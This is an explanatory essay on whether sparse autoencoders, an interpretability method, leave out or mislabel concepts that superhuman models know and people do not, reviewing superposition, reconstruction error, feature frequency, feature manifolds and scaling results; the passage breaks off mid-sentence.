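# Do sparse autoencoders miss or mislabel what a superhuman model knows that people do not?

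## Sparse autoencoders, their leftover error and the labels on their units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one. It takes that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and rewrites it as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set. Each pattern corresponds to one of the autoencoder's units, and people or language models then write a short, plain description of each unit. The method is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and its use has spread quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies that apply it to language processing.

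A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction never quite equals the model's original activity, and the labels on its units come from ideas that the labeler already has. These limits may be tolerable for a model that does what people can already do. But one reason to look inside a model that outperforms people is to learn things that people don't know. That knowledge could be in the part of the activity that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, or in a unit mislabeled as a familiar idea.

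### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an *activation*, a vector of $d$ numbers that holds what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines models from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families, all with $d$ below 5,000. Each position in the vector works roughly like one neuron, so the obvious way to read the vector would be to find out what each neuron stands for.

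This mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that the model represents more features than it has neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not anyone has found it. On this account, each feature has its own direction in the $d$-dimensional space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic reviews this picture, and the parts he now finds confusing, in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

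Two neurons can represent three features if the features have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, equally spaced around a circle. The first neuron then takes part in all three. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is $(1, 0)$. Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values recovers the right answer. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and each of them reads as 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

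It is unclear how closely real models follow this picture. Engels and colleagues cite work that challenges it, including circular representations in language models that need more than one dimension and "onion-like" features in synthetic recurrent networks that no linear subspace contains. They also cite an argument that the evidence supports only a weak version, in which some features are directions and others are not. A standard sparse autoencoder represents features as single directions, so it is less suited to capturing anything the model stores in another form.

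### The autoencoder and its loss

Given an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The formula for $z$ is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $m$ rows, adds another offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets most of the results to zero. The result is the sparse code $z$, a list of $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $d$. Each entry belongs to one unit, or *latent*. The formula for $\hat{x}$ is the decoder. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value in $z$, adds up the results and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. The full set of directions is the *dictionary*.

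Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z).$$

The squared term is the squared length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. $\Omega(z)$ penalizes activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Designs differ mainly in how they handle the penalty. A common choice is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, but this also shrinks the latents that stay active. The JumpReLU design instead penalizes the number of active latents and lets each one activate only above a learned threshold. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest values, setting the rest to zero.

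No term in this loss measures whether a latent means anything or whether the model needs the information for its task. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction with few active latents doesn't establish that the autoencoder has recovered the model's actual features, which requires separate evidence.

### Measuring what is left over

The *reconstruction error* is $e = x - \hat{x}$, a vector for each token. Two averages over tokens (written $\mathbb{E}$) summarize how an autoencoder performs. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction fails to capture, and $L_0$ is the average number of latents active on one token:

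$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}, \qquad L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the entries of $z$ that differ from zero.

An invented model has $d = 2$, four tokens, and four features that point right, up, left and down. Dictionary A has no latent for "down" and gets everything else exactly right. Dictionary B has all four latents, but its sparsity penalty has halved every value.

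| Activation | A rebuilds | Squared error (A) | Active latents (A) | B rebuilds | Squared error (B) | Active latents (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0 | 2 | (1.5, 2) | 6.25 | 2 |
| (−3, −4) | (−3, 0) | 16 | 1 | (−1.5, −2) | 6.25 | 2 |
| (4, −3) | (4, 0) | 9 | 1 | (2, −1.5) | 6.25 | 2 |
| (−4, 3) | (−4, 3) | 0 | 2 | (−2, 1.5) | 6.25 | 2 |

The mean activation is $(0, 0)$ and each activation has squared length 25, so the total variation is 100. Both dictionaries leave 25 of it unexplained, an FVU of 25%. $L_0$ is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. Only A lacks a whole feature, but nobody could tell this from the FVU.

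Real dictionaries are several orders of magnitude larger. One that Engels and colleagues use has about 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ of about 60, so roughly one latent in 270 is active on an average token.

### How a latent gets its label

Training does not label latents. To label one, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record how active the latent is on each token, and collect the passages where it is most active. A person or a language model then reads these passages and writes down what they have in common. Using a language model is called *automated labeling*, and it is the only practical method for millions of latents. Anthropic's labels include "Brain Sciences" and "Golden Gate Bridge". Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis. They rate the evidence for it as weak if it rests only on selected passages where the latent fires, moderate if the label predicts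 activity on unseen passages (the *detection score* measures something close to this), and stronger if the label also holds up when tested on near misses and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Writers on sparse autoencoders use "dark matter" for two different things. In the Anthropic notes of July 2024, Olah used it for features too rare for the autoencoder to resolve. His team's autoencoder had resolved 13 million features, and he argued from the information the Claude model holds about San Francisco that at least a hundred times as many must exist. He compared the method to a telescope, which shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves, and thought it possible that most of a network's features will stay out of reach. In a parenthesis he called these features "less important, since they're uncommon". The notes are meant to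 be read as a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so this is hardly a finding. Someone worried about omission would deny the assumption, since a concept may come up rarely and still decide the cases where it does.

Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean the variance in the activations that a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained, which FVU measures. They split the autoencoder's error into the part that a linear map of the activation predicts and the rest.

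An autoencoder could have almost no dark matter in the sense of Engels and colleagues and a great deal in Olah's. Suppose that a feature is present on one token in ten million, and that the autoencoder loses that token's whole activation. If the token varies about as much as any other, the loss adds one ten-millionth to the FVU, and a thousand such features would add 0.01 of a percentage point. The opposite can also happen, as with dictionary B above, which has an FVU of 25% and no missing feature. Engels and colleagues also cite a conjecture from earlier work on scaling that activations contain some dense component, such as Gaussian noise, which sparse dictionaries struggle to capture at any size. The FVU is therefore poor evidence of whether concepts are missing.

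### Looking under the lamp

The *streetlight effect* is named after an old joke about a man who loses his keys in the dark and looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. *Interpretability in the Wild* was an early paper to apply the image to interpretability, though it may not have been the first. It traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and explained the behavior with 28 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers called their work "streetlight interpretability" because they had picked a task on which they expected to succeed, and they warned that picking tasks this way favors behavior that is easy to interpret.

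*Streetlight bias*, for sparse autoencoders, is the tendency to find and report concepts that already have a name. Someone who faces 16,000 labels will open the latents whose labels look interesting. A latent that nobody can sum up in a phrase might be a discovery, even though it looks like a defect of the dictionary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe a similar confirmation bias, in which researchers want to see human-like concepts in networks and this influences their judgment of whether a concept in the machine matches their own.

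### What humans represent and what machines represent

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws what humans represent ($H$) and what machines represent ($M$) as two overlapping circles. The region $M - H$ ("M minus H") holds what only machines represent. In a 2022 conference keynote, reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she gave a famous example from this region. It was the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which commentators found very strange and which turned the game. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) blames years of disappointing interpretability research, some of it her own, on pretending that $M$ and $H$ are the same.

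We need a definition of a concept to decide what belongs in the circles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, defines a *concept* as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, contains nothing irrelevant, and can be passed on to another person or system. The paper gives the example of a beak, which anyone who understands the concept can use to identify birds. A *machine-only concept* is one that a model uses and people do not yet have. Many features will not count as concepts, since a model can represent a quirk of its training data that is of no use to anyone.

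Move 37 is weaker evidence for machine-only concepts than its fame suggests. Schut and colleagues say that superhuman ability can come from computing power alone, from new reasoning over existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack, and they exclude the first from what they call superhuman knowledge. AlphaGo searched through many continuations before it moved, and its surprising choice may owe much to that search. If so, the network need not contain any one new concept that explains the move. Hewitt and colleagues write only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept behind it.

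The boundary of $H$ is also unclear. Kim asks in her talk how anyone would know who is at the frontier of human knowledge, when even good doctors disagree with one another. For labels, the limit in practice is even narrower: what the labeler knows. A language model that handles protein chemistry poorly could give a vague name to something that any specialist would recognize at once. The label would then hide the concept from its readers, even though the concept is not machine-only.

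Hewitt and colleagues also expect that concepts which humans and machines seem to share will turn out, on inspection, to differ. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. They would rename it $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out. Theirs is a position paper that assumes human and machine concepts differ, so it gives a reason to look for such differences but no evidence of them.

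### The omission claim and the mislabeling claim

The worry about sparse autoencoders and superhuman models contains two separate claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against the other.

The *omission claim* is that the dictionary leaves out valuable machine-only concepts. The model uses them, but no latent or small group of latents represents them, and they end up in the reconstruction error. Autoencoders certainly lose some information, but the claim is that they disproportionately lose the concepts most worth learning. If this is true, replacing the activations with their reconstructions should reduce performance most on problems where the model beats people, and adding the error back should restore it. A simple classifier using the raw activations should detect concepts that the latents miss. Where researchers know in advance which concepts a model uses, the useful and unfamiliar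 ones should be missing more often than the familiar ones. If the claim is false, performance should drop about as much on superhuman skills as on ordinary ones, the raw activations should offer little that the latents lack, and unfamiliar concepts should appear in the dictionary about as often as familiar ones. Unfamiliar concepts might also be missing only because they are rare. The omission would still be real, but more data or a larger dictionary might fix it.

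The *mislabeling claim* is that the dictionary contains concepts people lack, but their latents have been given familiar labels. If this is true, a label should fit the passages where its latent is most active, but elsewhere the latent should sometimes fire on text the label doesn't cover or stay inactive on text it does. These exceptions should share something that helps with the task, and a new description based on them should predict the latent's activity better than the old label. If the claim is false, the exceptions should look like noise, and specialists who see the same passages without the label should choose much the same one.

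Hewitt and colleagues discuss an objection relevant to this test, that existing words may be enough because a longer combination of them can describe anything new. They grant that such a description may be possible for any concept, but answer that it would be too cumbersome to use. This concession narrows the mislabeling claim considerably, because the problem may be with labels of a few words, and a paragraph might do better. They also reject the view that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow, because they think superhuman models are likely to widen the gap. If they are right, short labels should fit the latents of stronger models worse than those of weaker ones, at least in the areas where the stronger models surpass people.

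Some cases would fit neither claim. A model might owe its advantage to a new combination of ordinary concepts, and the list of latents could include each concept, correctly labeled, without including the combination. This is plausible because Schut and colleagues count new connections between existing concepts as part of what lies in $M - H$. Both claims can also apply to a single concept, if one latent captures the familiar part of it and the rest goes into the error.

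## Theory: which concepts a sparse dictionary tends to leave out

A sparse autoencoder's training loss includes only squared error and latent activity, so we can predict, at least roughly, which features will get a latent.

### What a latent gains and what it costs

Suppose that a feature is present on a share $p$ of tokens, that its squared strength on those tokens averages $a^2$, and that its direction is perpendicular to every other feature's. Without a latent, it adds $p\,a^2$ to the expected squared error. A perfect latent removes this error, but it is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and an $L_0$ penalty charges $\lambda$ each time. The latent therefore lowers the loss by

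$$p\,a^2 - \lambda p = p\,(a^2 - \lambda).$$

Real features overlap, and other latents may already reconstruct part of this feature, so a latent for it can reduce squared error by at most $p\,a^2$.

Adding a latent for a feature lowers the loss if $a^2$ is above $\lambda$ and raises it if $a^2$ is below $\lambda$, however common the feature is. The dictionary has only $m$ latents, and the loss is lowest when they go to the features with the largest values of $p\,(a^2 - \lambda)$, so rare features come last unless they are extremely strong.

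Other designs treat weak features similarly. A penalty on absolute values adds $\lambda c$ to the loss for a latent with value $c$. For a feature of strength $a$, the total $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$ is smallest at $c = a - \lambda/2$. Every active latent is therefore $\lambda/2$ too small, and the latent for a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ stays at zero. A TopK autoencoder drops a weak feature on any token where $k$ stronger latents are active.

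The numbers in this table are illustrative, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Use of one more latent | $p$ | Squared strength recovered | Error saved | Added penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common feature of ordinary strength | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Splitting the latent of another common feature | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| A rare but very strong feature | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁵ |
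| A very common but weak feature | 10⁻¹ | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻² | −3 × 10⁻² |

The second row describes a feature that comes in two slightly different versions. A single latent for both recovers most of it. Using a separate latent for each version recovers the last tenth at no extra penalty, since only one of the two is active at a time. This split gains ten times as much as adding a latent for the rare feature, even though the rare feature is ten times as strong as the ordinary one in the first row. The autoencoder also has few examples of the rare feature to learn from. In 500 million tokens of training data, it would appear about 50 times, and the common one 500,000 times.

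### Coffee shops and chemical elements

Olah estimates in the Anthropic notes that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million his team had resolved, or more than a billion. Most of them would be far down this ranking. The dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah presumes that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, each correspondingly rarer in the data. He makes a similar argument about people, noting that Claude knew who he was but the team was a long way from finding a latent for him.

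A model could know about a coffee shop without having a separate feature for it, by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighborhood. Olah's argument therefore doesn't establish how many features a model has. It shows only that a dictionary with one latent for each thing the model knows would have to be enormous.

There is better evidence that how often a concept appears determines whether it gets a latent. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each, and a human rater judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. Sonnet could list every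 London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

The team then ran this test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts each, and compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. The dictionaries almost always had a latent for frequently mentioned elements, but not for rare ones. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were "dead" (they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens), and the 34-million-latent dictionary had only about 12 million live ones. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have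 an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

This agrees with the derivation if the concepts in each group have similar strengths. But the autoencoders' training data closely resembled Sonnet's, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept was missing because the autoencoder had rarely seen it or because Sonnet had rarely seen it. The count of live latents is also uncertain for rare concepts, since a latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens would usually count as dead. The team adds that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The test also covers only things with one-word names, so it cannot include concepts that only the model has.

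Later work is consistent with this result but does not repeat the measurement. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) began with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a general web corpus, and continued training an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2b on them. For comparison, they continued training another on the whole corpus. For each autoencoder, they took the ten next tokens that each latent most strongly promotes and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers were among them. The autoencoder trained on the retrieved text covered far more of the rare tokens, many of which were physics terms. Retrieval had raised $p$ for these terms, which should help according to the derivation.

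Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss itself. The frequency $p$ enters the derivation only because training minimizes an average over tokens. They replaced the average of the losses $L_i$ on $N$ tokens with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

which is close to the average for small $t$ and approaches the largest single loss as $t$ grows. With a large $t$, a token that the autoencoder rebuilds badly counts heavily even if nothing like it occurs elsewhere. This improved the detection of rare concepts, at some cost in how finely the latents could control the model.

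*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found no latent that specialized in birds with purple underparts, which appear in very few of the dataset's photographs. It also found that larger dictionaries match human annotations better even when the autoencoder is untrained, so part of any increase in coverage with dictionary size may be due to chance.

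### Splitting common features instead of finding rare ones

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary divide a concept that a smaller one already covers. The smallest of the three Sonnet dictionaries had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. The larger dictionaries also covered new concepts. Both had a group of earthquake latents, with nothing comparable nearby in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, and that finding the rest in every layer with the same method would take more computing power than training Sonnet had.

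How much splitting to expect depends on the shape of the features. Some features need more than one direction. For example, a model may place the days of the week around a circle, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, and midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah says in the Anthropic notes that such features can still be linear in the sense that matters, if they add to other features and if a stronger presence means a longer vector in the same direction. Each point on the circle then acts like a one-dimensional feature, and there are infinitely many such points.

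An autoencoder can rebuild a circle of radius 1 exactly with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down. Two of them are active at almost every point, which gives a loss of 0.20 at $\lambda = 0.1$. It can also give each latent its own arc, so that only one is active at a time. With eight equal arcs the leftover error is 0.05 and the loss is 0.15, and with 24 arcs the loss is 0.106. Each added latent lowers the loss slightly, and if the circle is common, these small reductions can exceed the reduction from using a latent for a rare feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found the same behavior, which they call *tiling*, when they trained real autoencoders on a circle. A *manifold* is a smooth curved shape like this, in any number of dimensions.

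Their theory treats training as a problem of dividing up latents. If feature $i$ is present with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it is present, the task is to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = m.$$

An on/off feature needs only one latent, so the dictionary represents the $m$ most frequent ones. The analysis of manifolds assumes that the loss on each one falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents it receives, and that the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Total loss is lowest when one more latent would reduce it by the same amount on any manifold, so the number of latents given to the $i$-th manifold, $n_i$, is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$.

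If the exponent $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, each manifold soon has enough latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $m$. If $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, that number grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the power is 0.7, so finding twice as many features takes about 2.7 times as many latents. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up most of the dictionary, and 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

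Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are in this second situation. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause trouble. But when the points also varied in length, as they would if a feature can vary in strength, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the worry. Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less useful. They get 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of Gemma autoencoders fire, but the slopes they report (−0.57 and −0.74) would make $\alpha$ negative in their own formula. They also checked directly for tiling by looking for latents with nearly identical directions. They found few in the Gemma autoencoders and a meaningful fraction in one for an image model.

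### The geometry that each design assumes

The effect of varying length makes sense because an ordinary latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. On a thin circle, such a boundary can cut off a short arc. But if some points lie much closer to the center, a boundary that cuts off a short arc of the outer points misses the inner ones.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generalize this observation in *Projecting Assumptions*. They show that each encoder applies a linear map and then, in most designs, moves the result to the nearest point of a fixed set, and that this determines the region of activation space where a latent can fire. For JumpReLU and basic ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the region is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), so these designs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. A TopK latent fires in a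 set of wedges, which suits concepts that differ in direction, and fixing $k$ builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

The theorem covers only these regions, and the evidence that autoencoders miss concepts that don't fit them comes from experiments. Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from their neighbors. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of a concept's points that the latent fires on with the share of its firings that are on that concept. A perfect match scores 1. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs reached 1 on a separable cluster but never passed 0.5 on an inseparable one, while an encoder they designed to measure distances scored 1 on both. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$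 exceeded the cluster's dimension. They found similar differences between designs for parts of speech in a small language model and for object classes in an image model.

A latent whose half-space covers a concept and some of its neighbors still detects the concept, but imprecisely. If it fires on every instance of the concept and on twice as many other points, its F1 is 0.5. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues write that for a concept outside a design's bounds, "the latent unit will never activate for it". Their experiment shows a milder failure, in which one latent is active for several concepts at once. Someone labeling that latent from its strongest examples might name only one of those concepts, so the result supports the mislabeling claim better than the omission claim.

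Evidence from a larger model also suggests mislabeling. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They distinguish three ways of representing a manifold: *capture*, where a small fixed group of latents spans it; *shattering*, where different latents represent separate pieces; and *dilution*, where many latents overlap and no small group is sufficient. They prove that capture is possible if the reconstruction is good and the dictionary includes the right directions, with no two directions too similar. For a manifold that takes up three dimensions, the cosine between any two directions has to be below 0.2.

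The trained autoencoders mostly showed dilution. Among the latents that responded to calendar years, some fired on years with the same final digit, and others responded to the decade. Reconstructing the whole curve took many more latents than the curve has dimensions, but the reconstruction did preserve it. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder must preserve the geometry to reconstruct well, and they locate the problem in how it divides that geometry among latents. They warn that anyone who inspects these latents one at a time may find no meaning in them, or a spurious one.

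They also looked for groups of latents that tended to fire together or in alternation. They recovered curves they already knew about, for temperature, color and political bias, and found one that nobody had identified before, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Scientists have words for measurement error, so the concept is not unique to models, but the finding shows that a dictionary can contain a structure that nobody would find by reading labels one at a time.

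The encoder can fail even when the dictionary has the right direction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that finding the right sparse code is hard even for a known dictionary, and that earlier work needed a specialized recurrent network to do it well. A single linear map followed by a threshold may be too simple to find that code, in which case some of what the dictionary could express ends up in the reconstruction error.

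### Does unfamiliar mean rare?

Whether a sparse dictionary leaves out a concept depends on the frequency, strength and shape of the concept's activations in the training data, not on whether people have a name for it. The claim that dictionaries tend to omit machine-only concepts therefore also requires that those concepts be rarer, weaker or harder for a dictionary to fit because of their shape than familiar ones.

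Sparse dictionaries don't depend on people having names for concepts, which can be an advantage. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, first looked for a record of which squares held black pieces and which held white. The model instead represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Templeton and colleagues mention this case as a reason to prefer dictionaries, which would not have built in the wrong assumption, though they didn't test one on it. The model's scheme was unfamiliar to the researchers, but the information was relevant at every move. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unknowns, but it defines a concept by a natural-language description. Its unknowns are therefore things nobody thought to look for, and people may already have words for them.

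There are still reasons to expect machine-only concepts to be rare. People tend to notice and name what they meet often, so unnamed patterns should be less common on average. A model also sees far more data than any person, so it might see thousands of examples of a combination of signs that a doctor sees twice in a career. If the model's advantage comes from such cases, it comes from the rare concepts that dictionaries cover worst.

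A sparse dictionary may also leave out a feature because its signal is weak. The loss measures how much of the activation a feature accounts for, which may not match how much the feature affects the output, since later layers can amplify a small signal. A model's advantage may come from adding up many faint cues that a person would ignore. If each cue has an $a^2$ below $\lambda$, the dictionary could drop all of them, even if they are common and together determine the answer.

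Some concepts may not be contained in a single activation. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) considers chess concepts that depend on a sequence of positions, which a standard autoencoder processes only one at a time. A model can also compute part of a feature in one layer and part in a later one, which Templeton and colleagues believe is common. They trained their autoencoders on the running total of all earlier layers' outputs, which helps with features spread over those layers but misses any part that a later layer adds.

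The case that unfamiliar concepts are more curved than familiar ones is the weakest, and the known examples don't support it. The curved features that researchers have described are mostly days, years, colors and temperatures, all of them familiar. This is partly because researchers usually look for curves by writing sentences that vary one known quantity and examining the shape of the resulting activations.

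However, the model's own training also minimizes an average over many examples, so it too does little to teach the model things that hardly ever matter. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyzes a toy network that has to compress many features into a few numbers and then restore them. The network is a model of superposition rather than a dictionary for reading activations, but leaving out a feature adds the same product to the loss as before, its frequency times its mean squared size. A concept that makes a model better than people across a whole field probably comes up in many of that field's problems. It should also affect the output strongly, or it would not improve the results.

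The model can nevertheless represent much rarer features than the dictionary can. With a cubic activation and 10 hidden units, and features that each occur less than once in a thousand inputs, the bounds that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove allow the toy network to reduce its loss by as much as restoring 1,000 features would, up to a constant factor. Without superposition it could restore only 10. Real models may likewise hold many features that are common enough for the model to learn but too rare for the dictionary. These could include machine-only concepts as well as things people already know, such as San Francisco's coffee shops. The theory predicts many omissions in this range, but it gives no reason to think that the most valuable concepts make up a large share of them.

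How often a concept occurs also depends on the text or games that researchers use to train the autoencoder. Suppose a chess concept matters in one position out of a thousand, and chess makes up one part in 100,000 of a general text corpus. The concept's frequency in the corpus is then 10⁻⁸, and the pattern from Sonnet suggests that a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents to include it. For an autoencoder trained only on a chess program's activations, the frequency is 10⁻³, and about a thousand latents might be enough. These figures are rough guesses, because the pattern comes from single-word concepts in one language model. But they suggest that omission should be worst for narrow skills in general-purpose models. Researchers can reduce it there by retraining the autoencoder on text from the field, as Muhamed and colleagues did with physics. They have to know which field to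 look in, but they don't need to know the concept.

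## Measurements of the unexplained part in language models

If a dictionary has no latent for a concept, most of what the concept adds to the activation ends up in the reconstruction error. Researchers can study this error without knowing which concepts to look for. They have measured how fast it shrinks as dictionaries grow and how much worse the model's predictions get when it is removed from the activation.

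### A floor that wider dictionaries do not remove

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models up to GPT-4. The largest had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. A power law described how the error fell with the number of latents, but it fit much better with a constant added. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the fitted law has the form

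$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k),$$

where $L$ is the FVU. At $k = 32$, the coefficients for GPT-4 work out to $A \approx 1.49$, $\alpha \approx 0.163$ and $B \approx 0.20$. Doubling the number of latents therefore removes about 11% of the first term and none of the second. The table gives values computed from the fitted law. Its last row extrapolates far beyond any dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained.

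| Latents | FVU at $k = 32$ | Floor at $k = 32$ | FVU at $k = 128$ | Floor at $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

If the error consisted only of features too rare to have a latent yet, it should keep falling as the dictionary grows. A floor suggests that the error also contains something else, which Gao and colleagues conjecture may be noise or some other structure. But the floor is an extrapolation, and a very slow decline would look much the same over a limited range of widths.

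They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same error at a fixed $k$, and that the error fell more slowly as the dictionary got wider. Unless the methods improve, dictionaries for models that outperform people will probably leave more unexplained, but this finding does not show which features they would miss.

### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues started from this floor and asked what the error consists of. They ran 300 passages of general text, each 1,024 tokens long, through two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which autoencoders rebuild more easily, and kept about 247,000 activations. They used autoencoders from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

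Their first regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation. They report an $R^2$ (the share of the variation it accounts for) between 70% and 95%, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the length of the activation, did much worse in most layers.

If an autoencoder missed features, the squared length of its error would be linearly predictable from the activation. Suppose the error consists of two perpendicular features, with strengths 2 and 3 when present. Its squared length is then 4, 9 or 13, depending on which features are present. The dot product of the activation with twice the first direction plus three times the second gives exactly the same number. But an autoencoder that only shrank every activation by the same factor would also produce a predictable error, because the error would be proportional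 to the activation, whose own squared length is almost perfectly predictable in this way.

The second regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix $P$ fitted to make $Px$ as close as possible to $e$. The prediction $Px$ is the *linear error*, and the remainder $e - Px$ is the *nonlinear error*. Here $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for dictionaries with more latents or a higher $L_0$. Engels and colleagues then define

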